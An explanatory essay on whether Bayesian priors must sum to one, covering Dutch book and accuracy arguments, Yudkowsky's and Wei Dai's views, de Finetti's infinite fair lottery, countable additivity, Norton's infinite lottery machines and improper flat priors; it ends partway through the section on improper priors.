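# Whether a prior must be normalised in the world or only in the agent's own uncertainty

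## What normalising a prior means, and the two things it could be demanded of

In Bayesian probability theory, a prior is the set of weights that an agent (a person or a computer program) gives its hypotheses before it takes a body of evidence into account. A prior is normalised when the weights over all the possibilities add up to one. The usual reason for requiring this of an agent is that beliefs with any other total are incoherent, in a sense that philosophers have made precise. Some writers also use such weights to describe reality itself, for example how much each branch of a branching universe counts, which raises the question of whether reality must have a finite total too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, asked this in 2013 about a prior he was proposing for an AI, but did not settle it.

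An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a box holds two coins, a fair one and one with heads on both sides, and the agent draws one without looking. It gives each hypothesis about the coin a credence of 0.5. Then it tosses the coin and sees heads. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior credence by the probability of the observation on that hypothesis, and divides each product by the sum of the products:

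new credence in H = (prior credence in H × probability of the evidence if H is true) ÷ (sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

For the two-headed coin the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and for the fair coin it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.75, gives new credences of 2/3 and 1/3. A second head would change them to 4/5 and 1/5. Starting with weights of 50 and 50 would give products of 50 and 25 after the first head, and the same credences of 2/3 and 1/3, because dividing by the sum removes any common factor.

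### The axioms, and which part of them is a convention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual axioms of probability, here in terms of credences:

- No credence is below 0.
- A tautology, a statement that is true by logic alone, has credence 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Normalisation follows from the last two together. If an agent's hypotheses exclude one another and one of them has to be true, then "H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ" has credence 1, which is also the sum of the credences in the separate hypotheses. Views differ on what counts as "has to be true". According to the encyclopedia entry, some authors require credence 1 only in tautologies, others in every logical truth or every necessary truth. All of these versions require it in "It will rain or it will not", but none requires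 it in "One of these three theories of dark matter is correct". A physicist who makes her credences in the three theories add up to one is therefore assuming something about the world that does not follow from logic.

The textbook chapter *Probabilism* describes the range from 0 to 1 as a convention of representation, since people could have measured belief from 0 to 100 or from −100 to +100. Once they have fixed the top of the scale at 1, it makes no sense to speak of believing something to degree 7. The chapter describes the other two axioms as more substantive. Similarly, setting a prior's total to 1 rather than 100 is a choice of unit, but requiring the total to be finite is a substantive constraint. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so halving each of them gives a normalised prior. If every whole number gets a weight of 1, the total is infinite and no division will bring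 it to 1. The agent can still compare any two numbers (they are equally likely), but it cannot say what share of the whole any of them has.

### The sure-loss argument

The best-known argument that credences must add up to one uses bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. For this purpose, *"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule* (2013), a paper on quantum foundations, defines your credence in an event as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At that price, you would buy or sell any number of tickets.

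An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain will pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends $1.20, gets back $1 and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If its credences are instead 0.5 and 0.3, it will sell the two tickets for $0.80 in total and owe $1 tomorrow, so it again loses $0.20. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from such trades unless the two credences sum to exactly 1.

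The same sum for any list of hypotheses shows where the number 1 comes from. An agent that buys one ticket on each hypothesis pays the total of its credences and gets back $1 for each hypothesis that turns out true:

gain = (number of true hypotheses) − (total of the credences)

So the argument assumes that exactly one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If all of them might be false, an agent whose probabilities total 0.9 no longer faces a sure loss. When it sells the tickets, it loses $0.10 if one hypothesis is true and gains $0.90 if none is. A total above 1 still guarantees a loss, since the tickets can never pay more than $1, but totals below 1 are now allowed. Lists that leave out the truth are common in practice, and they matter for AI systems. If exactly two hypotheses on the list had to be true, the fair total would be 2.

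This calculation doesn't use a world measure, meaning a weighting that belongs to reality rather than to anyone's beliefs. It only needs each ticket to pay out if its claim is true. Yudkowsky's example in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* is the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, which he took to be unknown. He thought it foolish to refuse to assign it a probability, since you might then pass up a bet of $1 to win $1,000 that the digit is not 4. The digit has only one value, so there is no weighting in reality over the ten candidates. But an agent that prices ten $1 tickets, one for each candidate, at $0.11 each and buys them all still loses ten cents for certain.

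Even where the world contains something like a weighting, an agent's credences need not match it. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky imagines being told only that a coin is biased. The coin's own tendency to land heads can then be anything except 0.5, but 0.5 is still the sensible credence in heads if you do not know which way the bias goes.

The argument has limits, which the encyclopedia entry describes. An agent can refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that an incoherent agent is equally open to a sure gain if somebody takes the other side of the same bets, an argument he calls a "Czech Book". He repairs the original argument by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent will then take any sure gain on offer, so incoherence brings no advantage. John Kemeny and R.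 Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Ramsey, and Bruno de Finetti after Ramsey, thought of the fault as a kind of inconsistency. On that reading the bookmaker hardly matters, and the fault of the agent in the example is that it values a dollar at $1.20 when the dollar is described as two weather tickets.

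### The accuracy argument

In 1998 James Joyce introduced an alternative to the gambling argument, based on the aim of having credences close to the truth. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and an agent's inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between its credences and those values. With credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, the inaccuracy is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it does not. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72. They are closer to the truth in both cases, so the agent could have known in advance that it would do better with them. The argument uses a norm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) takes from decision theory, that an agent should not choose an option when another is better in every possible state of the world. The theorem is that credences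 obey the axioms exactly when no rival credences are more accurate in every possible state. Almost all the proofs covered only finitely many propositions until *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extended the result to some infinite sets. As with the tickets, the score assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, and it has no term for how real anything is.

### Yudkowsky's question

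One reason someone might want reality to have a finite total comes from *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's post of May 2013. He proposed a prior that lowers a hypothesis's weight both for its complexity and for the number of people you alone could affect if it were true. He then asked, in effect, whether a single reality could be in a state where this prior's weights are the true frequencies, or whether the prior makes sense only as uncertainty over realities, none of which corresponds to it.

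His tentative answer was a multiverse that contains a finite amount of "magical reality fluid", a deliberately naive name for how real each thing is, chosen so that he would not mistake his confusion for a theory. He added in brackets that perhaps the map needs this property over its uncertainty, while the territory does not have to work the same way. His answer is slightly surprising because five years earlier, in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, he had held that "there is no such thing as a probability that isn't in any mind".

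The caveat separates two demands. A prior is normalised in the agent when the agent's credences over its own hypotheses add up to one. It is normalised in the world when there is a world measure with a finite total, so that it can be scaled to one. Either can hold without the other. An agent's credences about a digit of pi can add up to one even if there is no world measure, and a universe with a finite world measure could still contain someone whose credence is 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Linking the two requires a further principle, for instance that an agent's credence in being at some place in reality should equal that place's share of the world measure. An agent that follows this principle does need the world measure to have a finite total, because a share is a part divided by the whole.

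### Wei Dai's four readings of a probability

Whether to accept such a principle depends on what one thinks a probability is. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong by the computer engineer Wei Dai, lists four views he had considered or held, all of which treat probabilities as weights on possible worlds.

If only one possible world is real, probabilities express uncertainty about which one it is. Dai takes this to be the mainstream view. Exactly one statement of the form "this world is the real one" is true, so the ticket argument applies and the agent's credences must sum to one. Reality consists of a single world and needs no weighting. Dai finds it arbitrary that one particular world should be real. He adds that most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. Since nobody has any information about the process that made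 one world real, he also sees no way to decide what the probabilities should be.

Alternatively, all possible worlds are real and the agent is uncertain which one it is in. Tickets on "this world is real" would then all pay, so with a thousand worlds their fair prices would total 1,000. The tickets have to be on "I am in this world", because exactly one of those pays, provided the agent is in only one world. The agent must therefore normalise its self-locating credence, which is its credence about which observer, place or time in reality is its own. That is still a fact about the agent, and all the worlds can be equally real. Dai's difficulty is that before any observation there seems to be no reason to expect one world more than another, yet "we can't let all their weights be equal". He presumably has infinitely many worlds in mind, since equal weights above zero would then have an infinite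 total, whereas a thousand worlds could each have a weight of 1/1,000.

The demand for normalisation applies to the world itself only if probabilities measure how real each world is. Dai mentions "measure" and "reality fluid" as names for this view. Even then, the demand arises because the agent wants its credences to match each world's share of the total reality. If that total is infinite, there are no shares to match, but an agent who never meant to match them could still have coherent credences about where it is. Dai's objections in the case of a single real world also apply here, almost unchanged. It seems arbitrary which worlds get more reality, and before observing anything we know nothing about the process that assigns it.

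The last view is that all possible worlds are real and a probability expresses how much one cares about each. Dai motivates it by pointing out that in standard decision theory an agent multiplies probabilities by utilities (numbers for how good the outcomes are) and adds up the products. Weights that express caring can be used in the same sum. The case for normalising is much weaker on this view, because nothing here is true or false and the ticket argument does not apply. Multiplying all the weights by 100 multiplies every option's score by 100, which doesn't change the choice. Even an infinite total can be harmless. If an agent's options affect three worlds and leave infinitely many others unchanged, it can compare the options on those three alone. The sums it compares must converge, and that depends on the utilities as much as on the weights.

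Dai admits that it seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about, but thinks this may be less of a problem, since people are perhaps allowed arbitrary values. He also concedes that the move may only add another hard problem to those already classed as "values". A commenter under the post asked why, if the weights are a matter of taste, one shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as one wishes. Someone replied that people do care about other worlds, and that a person who became convinced that all worlds are real would probably not start putting all their money into lottery tickets.

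Dai's main complaint against all four is arbitrariness. He argues that a prior held before any observation should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. His example is a prior that treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) on random input. There are many such machines, so the prior contains information about which one its author picked. Evolution might have built sensible expectations into our genes, but that only moves the question to the prior that evolution started from. Dai leans towards the caring view because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it.

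This complaint is about how a prior divides up its total. Normalisation constrains only the total, so it requires little of a prior. Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective* gives the example of a mind born with a prior that assigns 0.9 to its winning the lottery. Such a mind can be perfectly coherent and, by its own standards, have no reason to change. Yudkowsky still denies that all priors are equally good, but he grants that anyone who judges between them uses a prior of their own to do so.

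### Doubts about objective priors and about bets

David Matolcsi starts from the same discomfort in a later LessWrong post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*. If a friend thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, Matolcsi does not want to treat this as a matter of taste. One remedy would be an objective prior that everybody ought to share, and the candidate he examines is Solomonoff induction, which treats every hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. He doubts that it can define what probabilities are. It gives probability zero to any universe that no program could produce, so anyone using it would have to conclude that trustworthy aliens were lying if they reported a device that solves uncomputable problems. It also depends on the choice of machine, as Dai had said, and on some contrived machine "the laws of physics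 plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. Defenders answer that the choice of machine changes the probabilities only by a constant factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. Matolcsi replies that he has limited evidence and has to decide now whether to open the door. He also worries about how the prior handles an observer's location and the possibility of living in a simulation, and he thinks that most of these problems affect every formal prior he can think of.

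That leaves bets, which he likes much better. If he would bet on rain at 30% odds but not at 40%, and is indifferent at 37%, then 37% is his probability. The difficulty is what to bet with. Ten dollars is not worth much during hyperinflation, so the price he would pay for a ticket on hyperinflation reflects both how likely he thinks it is and what money would be worth if it happened. The sure-loss argument still requires the prices of a ticket on hyperinflation and a ticket against it to add up to the price of a sure dollar, because together the tickets return exactly one dollar, but this does not guarantee that each price equals his credence.

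Matolcsi tries using experiences instead of money as the stakes of bets, and tests the idea on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. With money, she breaks even by risking $1 to gain $2 on heads at each waking, which implies a probability of 1/3. With chocolate, she chooses at each waking between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting one if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she is indifferent between the two. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, p is again 1/3. If having the identical experience twice is no better than having it once, only the chance of having it at least once matters. Betting on heads gives her that chance with probability 1/2. The random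 number gives it with probability p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, which averages (3p − p²)/2. Setting that equal to 1/2 gives p ≈ 0.382.

So the number depends on a view about the value of repeated experiences, which is Matolcsi's objection. The numbers for heads and tails also fail to normalise. A bet on tails gives her the experience with probability 1/2 too, so the same calculation puts tails at 0.382, and the two numbers add up to 0.764 rather than 1. Beauty has made no mistake, because the ticket argument assumes that two prizes together are worth the sum of what they are worth apart, and for someone with her values they are not.

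The least problematic betting prize Matolcsi can find is a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by events on Earth. It solves the problem of hyperinflation and returns Sleeping Beauty's probability to 1/3. It fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because one would have to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He still uses probabilities for rain and hyperinflation, and interprets them as bets for planets, assuming that the world is material and not a simulation. When asked for the probability that he is in a simulation, he declines to give one and asks what the person would be betting on or has to decide.

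## A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

The usual sure-loss argument deals with a finite list of hypotheses. Bruno de Finetti also considered an infinite list, using a lottery with one ticket for each whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Exactly one ticket will win, and the draw favours none of them. An agent that knows this is certain that some ticket will win and would like to give every ticket the same credence. Whether it can do both depends on whether the rule for adding probabilities applies to infinitely many tickets or only to finitely many.

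The usual axioms let an agent add the probabilities of any finite number of exclusive events, a rule called finite additivity. Countable additivity extends this to infinite lists whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made an equivalent rule one of his axioms in the 1930s, and much of modern probability theory depends on it. But according to the philosopher Colin Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), Kolmogorov claimed only that researchers had found the rule expedient.

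Suppose the agent's credence in each ticket is some number ε.

- If ε is above zero, take any whole number N larger than 1/ε. The first N tickets then have a total of N × ε, which is more than 1. With a credence of one in a million per ticket, for example, the first 1,000,001 tickets already exceed the limit.
- If ε is zero, countable additivity puts the credence in "some ticket wins" at 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. The agent is certain of that claim, so it should be 1.

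Finite additivity is enough to rule out giving every number the same positive probability ε. Ruling out a probability of zero requires countable additivity, so the dispute is about that case.

### Giving up equal weights

One answer is to keep countable additivity and let the credences differ. The agent could give ticket 1 a credence of 1/2, ticket 2 1/4, ticket 3 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. A lottery with these chances can be run by tossing a fair coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses.

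Weights that halve with each ticket heavily favour small numbers, with the first ten tickets sharing 1,023/1,024 of the total. Other weights can spread the total more widely, but they can't remove the bias, because if the weights sum to one, some finite run of tickets from the start must hold at least 99.9% of the total. De Finetti found it strange that a purely formal axiom should constrain an agent's opinions so much. He also pointed out that people accept equal weights on a finite set of tickets and a uniform distribution over the points of a line, and he saw no reason to forbid equal treatment only for the whole numbers.

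### Keeping only finite additivity

De Finetti's answer was to require only finite additivity. Each ticket then gets a credence of 0, as does every finite group of tickets, while the whole lottery gets 1. Infinite groups can get credences in between, such as 1/2 for the even numbers. A credence of 0 no longer means that the agent thinks the event is impossible, since one of these tickets will win.

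The agent's credence that some ticket wins is 1, so this prior is normalised in that sense, but its credences in the separate tickets add up to 0. The two totals must be equal for a finite list of hypotheses but can differ for an infinite one. The claim that an agent's prior "must add up to one" is therefore ambiguous when the list is infinite, unless it specifies which total is meant.

One argument against de Finetti's prior is that it exposes an agent to a sure loss. An agent that gives each ticket a credence of 0 of winning regards $0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if its number comes up. A customer can then take a ticket for every number for free, and the agent will owe $1 whichever number comes up.

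De Finetti knew this and did not accept it as a refutation. The argument assumes that a package of bets is fair if each bet in it is fair. He thought this was false even for small packages, because people dislike risk, but he considered it a good enough approximation when the stakes are low and the bets are few. According to Howson, the arguments for the finite axioms never need more than three bets at once. The argument for countable additivity needs infinitely many, and de Finetti considered it circular to assume that fairness carries over to an infinite package. He therefore called credences coherent if no *finite* set of bets guarantees a loss, and his lottery passes that test. Bartha (2004), in *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery*, also tries to save the lottery, by generalising the betting framework slightly.

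An agent that is indifferent to a bet might decline it. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, rules this out by building on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's idea that agents need only accept bets they regard as strictly favourable. The customer now pays 1/3 of a dollar for ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3 and so on. The agent thinks every ticket is worthless, so it regards each sale as strictly favourable. The payments add up to 50 cents, but the agent owes $1 whichever ticket wins.

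Easwaran adds the bonuses so that the argument doesn't also rule out uniform distributions over a line, which statisticians and physicists use all the time. Suppose an infinitely thin dart lands somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, with a uniform distribution. Each point has probability 0, so without the bonuses, an agent that gave away a $1 ticket on every point would lose $1 for certain. But a line has too many points to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uncountably many positive bonuses always add up to infinity. The agent would therefore collect an infinite amount of money and have no sure loss. Easwaran concludes that countable additivity is a principled place to stop.

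Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, do not see why an agent who is free to refuse infinitely many fair bets would have to accept infinitely many favourable ones. Their complaint seems reasonable, because de Finetti objected to infinite packages of bets, and making each bet slightly more attractive doesn't answer that objection.

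Easwaran's other argument compares the fair lottery with the coin-tossing one, without using bets. In the coin lottery, ticket 1 has probability 1/2 and ticket 20 has a probability of about one in a million, while in the fair lottery both have probability 0. Every ticket holder would be better off if the organisers switched to the coin lottery, even though both lotteries have exactly one winner. Easwaran takes this to be absurd. He proposes a Comparative Principle, which forbids two probability functions over the same exclusive and exhaustive possibilities from differing in this way, and he shows that a numerical probability function obeys it only if it is countably additive.

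Seidenfeld and colleagues accept the mathematics but think the Comparative Principle is too demanding. They consider an agent with probabilities for every sentence built from infinitely many atomic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Finitely additive probabilities exist for these sentences, but none obeys the principle for every countably infinite set of possibilities. An agent that insisted on the principle in this case could have no numerical probabilities.

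### Knowing in advance what the evidence will show

De Finetti's prior has a more troubling consequence for learning. If you would be at least 70% confident of rain whichever day of the week it turned out to be, you should be at least 70% confident of rain before you learn the day. Credences are conglomerable if your credence in a claim always lies within the range of values it could take after you learn which of a list of exclusive possibilities is true. Finite additivity guarantees this for finite lists, and countable additivity guarantees it for countable ones. Under fairly general conditions, a prior that is only finitely additive, like de Finetti's, violates it for some countably infinite list.

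Howson retells an example that the mathematician Lester Dubins sent to de Finetti. A screen is about to show a whole number. The agent gives a credence of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the number comes from the fair lottery, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it comes from the coin lottery. Suppose the screen shows 7. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the probability of a 7 under that hypothesis, which gives 1/2 × 0 = 0 for the fair lottery and 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256 for the coin lottery. Dividing each product by their sum gives a new credence of 0 in the fair lottery and 1 in the coin lottery. Any other number would lead to the same result. So before the agent looks at the screen, it is undecided between the hypotheses, even though it is certain that it will reject the fair lottery once it looks.

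Seidenfeld and colleagues show how to turn such a failure into a loss. In this example, their method could work as follows. Before the number appears, the agent sells a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lottery is the source. It charges $0.55, five cents above the ticket's fair price. For each whole number, the agent also agrees to buy the same kind of ticket for $0.95 if that number appears; otherwise the deal is called off. This price is five cents below the $1 at which the agent will then value the ticket. Exactly one of these purchases goes through, so the two tickets cancel and the agent loses 40 cents.

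The agent has to agree to infinitely many conditional bets, but only two of them ever involve any money, so aversion to the risk of a huge package is a weaker reason to refuse here. However, the recipe does not clearly favour countable additivity, because Seidenfeld and colleagues show that it also works against countably additive distributions, such as the uniform one over a line, if the set of possibilities is uncountable.

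De Finetti conceded that the example looked odd, but thought such surprises were "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also suggested a better strategy, which was to bet on the coin lottery if the number is no greater than a chosen cut-off, and on the fair lottery otherwise. With a cut-off of 10, this strategy is right with probability 1 if the fair lottery is the source, and with probability 1,023/1,024 if the coin lottery is. Before the number is drawn, its overall chance of success is about 99.95%. An agent that follows Bayes' rule always bets on the coin lottery, so it succeeds half the time.

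Howson agrees that the betting strategy is sound, but not that it removes the inconsistency. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), he had sided with de Finetti against countable additivity and concluded that conditionalisation, the practice of updating by Bayes' rule, had to be abandoned. In the posthumous paper he calls that a strategy of despair and rejects the fair lottery instead.

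Howson's new argument starts from the idea that valid deduction should preserve certainty. The finite axioms already ensure that an agent who gives credence 1 to each of finitely many premises also gives credence 1 to whatever follows from them. Howson extends this requirement to a countable infinity of premises. In the fair lottery, the agent gives credence 1 to "ticket 1 does not win", "ticket 2 does not win", and so on for every ticket. Together these statements imply that no ticket wins, which the agent is sure is false. The new rule therefore excludes the fair lottery, and with it Dubins's example, but it is weaker than countable additivity. Howson leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity as well.

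The argument depends on treating credence 1 as certainty, which a defender of de Finetti could reject. The agent knows that ticket 7 might win, and gives it credence 0 only because no positive number is small enough. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, draws this distinction for the dart. An agent can have credence 1 that the dart will miss the point 0.2 without being as confident of this as she is that it will land somewhere on the line. Howson himself needs something similar, since he does not extend his rule to uncountably many premises, which would rule out the dart too.

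Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten give every ticket the same positive infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number, in an extended number system where the total can still be 1. This distinguishes an unlikely ticket from an impossible one. But it does not help with Dubins's example, because an infinitesimal is still smaller than 1/128 or any other chance in the coin lottery. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has pointed out that, whatever number the agent sees, it ends up all but certain that the number came from the coin lottery.

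### A machine whose chances are not probabilities

The philosopher John Norton thinks all these attempts are wrong to start by assuming that the chances are probabilities. In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, a chapter of his book on inductive inference, he imagines a physical device that picks a whole number without favouring any, and asks what its chances would be like. His condition for a fair draw is label independence, which means that rearranging the numbers among the outcomes would change nothing relevant to the chances. A good roulette wheel meets this condition because swapping the numbers on its pockets leaves it just as fair.

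On an infinite machine, label independence conflicts even with finite additivity. Divide the whole numbers into four groups, {1, 5, 9, …}, {2, 6, 10, …}, {3, 7, 11, …} and {4, 8, 12, …}. Swapping 1 with 2, 5 with 6, 9 with 10 and so on exchanges the first two groups, so they have the same chance. The same goes for every other pair of groups, so if the chances are probabilities, each group has probability 1/4. But {1, 5, 9, …} can also be paired off with all the remaining numbers, {2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, …}, by matching 1 with 2, 5 with 3, 9 with 4, 13 with 6 and so on. These two sets would then each have probability 1/2. Since {1, 5, 9, …} cannot have a probability of both 1/4 and 1/2, Norton concludes that the chances are not probabilities. Pruss (2020), in *Label independence and lotteries*, notes that such a contradiction arises whenever even one infinite set of tickets has a well-defined probability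 and infinitely many tickets lie outside it.

One can keep probabilities by choosing a preferred order for the tickets. In the usual order, half of the first thousand numbers are even, as are half of the first million, which suggests giving the even numbers a probability of 1/2. Listing the same numbers as two odds, one even, two odds, one even and so on would give them 1/3. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought this showed that the question was badly posed, because an infinite set has no probabilities until somebody specifies the limiting process that produces it. Norton replies that a preferred order is an extra fact about the machine, and that a fair machine doesn't have one. He adds that cosmologists face a real case of this kind.

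Norton's alternative makes a set's chance depend only on how many outcomes it contains and how many it leaves out, so the even numbers have the same chance as the multiples of a thousand. In *Comparative infinite lottery logic*, Parker (2020) replies to Norton with a less drastic proposal that drops numerical values and keeps only comparisons between events. These comparisons can treat every ticket alike and still obey a comparative form of additivity.

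None of this affects an agent's credences unless something connects them to the machine's chances. The usual connection is the Principal Principle, which David Lewis stated in 1980. Under this principle, if you know that the chance of an event is x and have no further information about the outcome, your credence in it should be x. This is why your credence in heads should be 1/2 when you know that a coin is fair. The principle could also carry a failure of normalisation from the world to the agent, because if the chances do not sum to 1, credences that match them will not either.

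Norton's chances, however, are not numbers between 0 and 1, so a credence cannot equal them. Taken literally, the principle does not apply to his machine, and the agent could use the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without violating it. But a weaker principle, that one should be equally confident of events one knows to have equal chances, is enough to cause trouble. (DiBella describes Parker using Lewis's principle to reach a conclusion of this kind about infinite coin tosses.) The agent must then set a single price for a $1 ticket on any of the four groups, and the same price for a ticket on {2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, …}. At $0.25, it will sell one ticket on {1, 5, 9, …} and another on all the other numbers for a total of $0.50, and owe $1. At $0.50, it will buy a ticket on each of the four groups for a total of $2 and get back $1. No price avoids both losses. De Finetti's defence does not help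 here, because no more than four bets are involved.

So an agent that knew it was facing Norton's machine would have to stop matching its credences to the chances, or stop having credences that are probabilities. Norton gives up the probabilities. He holds that the facts of each domain determine how evidence supports hypotheses there, so if the facts do not supply probabilities, the support for each outcome is not a probability either. The sure-loss argument suggests that an agent should instead keep its credences as probabilities and stop matching them to the chances, at least if it has to set prices.

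### Could anyone build it?

If such a machine is impossible, the conflict may never arise. Norton (2017), in *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, accepts that a self-contradictory lottery would be useless for testing ideas about inference, and looks for a design that works. One argument for impossibility imagines two machines running side by side. Whatever number the first draws, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so the second seems almost sure to draw a larger one. The same reasoning shows that the first is almost sure to draw a larger number than the second. Norton answers that what is true for each particular number need not be true for all pairs of numbers, which amounts to rejecting conglomerability.

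Designs for such a lottery tend to fail. In one, a flea jumps along a row of N cells and stops at random, with probabilities that give it the same chance, 1/N, of ending in any cell. For ten cells, it stops in the first with probability 1/10, in the second with probability 1/9 if it gets that far, and so on. As the row gets longer, the probability of stopping in any given cell shrinks towards zero. In the limit of an infinite row, the flea never stops, so the design no longer gives a lottery.

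Norton (2019), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, argues that every machine made from ordinary randomisers, such as coins, dice and spinning pointers, has the same kind of flaw. One such machine uses a pointer that is equally likely to stop at any angle. The rational angles (those that are a fraction of a full turn) can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each could stand for a ticket. But the pointer stops at a rational angle with probability zero, so the machine almost never gives a result.

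For the draw to always produce a ticket, the designer has to assign every angle to a ticket while keeping the draw fair. A standard construction sorts the angles into families, where two angles belong to the same family if they differ by a rational angle, and picks one angle from each family. The picked angles form the set for ticket 1. Rotating this set by each rational angle between zero and a full turn gives the sets for the other tickets. Every angle belongs to exactly one ticket, and the draw is fair because the sets are rotated copies of one another. These sets cannot have a probability, by the same reasoning that ruled out both zero and positive values of ε.

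The difficult step is picking one member from each family. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that such a selection exists but does not specify one, and nobody has explicitly defined such a set. So even someone who could measure the pointer's angle perfectly could not tell which ticket had won. Norton concludes that such a machine either succeeds with probability zero or produces a result that no one can read. Adopting finite additivity would not help, because it provides no way to define the sets. He acknowledges that the argument relies on widely believed but unproven mathematical assumptions.

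He also allows an exception from quantum mechanics. A particle with an exactly known momentum has a wave function spread evenly over all of space. If space is divided into numbered intervals of equal length, measuring the particle's position picks one of them, with none favoured. The standard rule for quantum probabilities gives each interval a weight of 1, so the total is infinite and cannot be scaled to 1. This would be a failure of normalisation in the world itself. The example is only as convincing as the assumption that a particle can be in such a state, rather than one spread over a very large but finite region.

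Without a machine, the remaining reason for equal credences is ignorance. Norton mentions in a footnote that the same puzzle arises for subjective belief, but the agent has more freedom there. If it does not know how somebody chose a whole number, it does not know that the choice was fair, so unequal credences do not contradict anything it knows.

### The dart again

DiBella argues that people who reject the fair lottery because it violates countable additivity should also object to a uniform distribution over a line, which is countably additive and which they usually accept. He works with comparisons of probability rather than numbers, and uses a comparative counterpart of countable additivity called monotone continuity. Under this condition, if each event in a series includes the one before, and an event B is at least as probable as every event in the series, then B must also be at least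 as probable as their union.

Suppose the dart can land anywhere from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Let B be the event that it lands somewhere other than 0. B is at least as probable as landing below 1/2, because it lacks the point 0 but includes the point 1/2, which is equally probable, and everything beyond it. By the same reasoning, B is at least as probable as landing below 3/4, below 7/8, and so on. The union of these events is the dart landing anywhere, so by monotone continuity B is at least as probable as that. But if a possible outcome must always be more probable than an impossible one, B is less probable than landing anywhere, because it excludes the point 0. That requirement therefore conflicts with monotone continuity.

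That last assumption is the contested one. Timothy Williamson argues against it by imagining a coin tossed for ever. He compares getting heads on every toss with getting heads on every toss from the second onwards. The first requires one more head, but he takes the two to be equally probable because both are endless runs of heads. It follows that an endless run of heads is no more probable than an impossible event. DiBella replies that two events can be alike in themselves and still differ in probability because they relate differently to other events.

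He concludes that anyone who rejects the fair lottery because of countable additivity should also reject uniform distributions, but he does not claim that uniform distributions are incoherent. He adds that they could still use the uniform distribution in statistics and physics, as a mathematical tool that does not exactly represent anything in the world or the beliefs of an ideally rational agent.

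## Flat priors over unbounded quantities, in statistics and in the fine-tuning argument

Equal positive weights over all the whole numbers have an infinite total, which de Finetti avoided by giving every ticket a credence of zero. Statisticians often accept the infinite total instead, and call such a prior improper. They usually do so because they want to favour no value of an unknown quantity. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes’ Law*, describes how Jaynes and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys made this idea exact. They held that complete ignorance about where a quantity lies should look the same after any shift along the line. The interval from 0 to 1 then gets the same weight as the interval from 1,000 to 1,001, and since the line has no end, the weights add up to infinity. Ignorance about a quantity's scale also gives an infinite total, because the ranges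 from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and so on must all get equal weight.

### Letting the evidence do the normalising

Suppose an instrument measures a voltage with errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 millivolts. A statistician gives every possible voltage, positive or negative, a prior weight of 1. Four readings average 50 millivolts. The products in Bayes' rule peak at 50 and fall away so quickly on both sides that their total is finite, so the statistician can divide by that total. The posterior (the credences after the evidence) is a normal distribution centred on 50 millivolts with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 95% of the credence between 48 and 52. A prior weight of 1,000 everywhere would have given the same posterior, because the constant cancels in the division.

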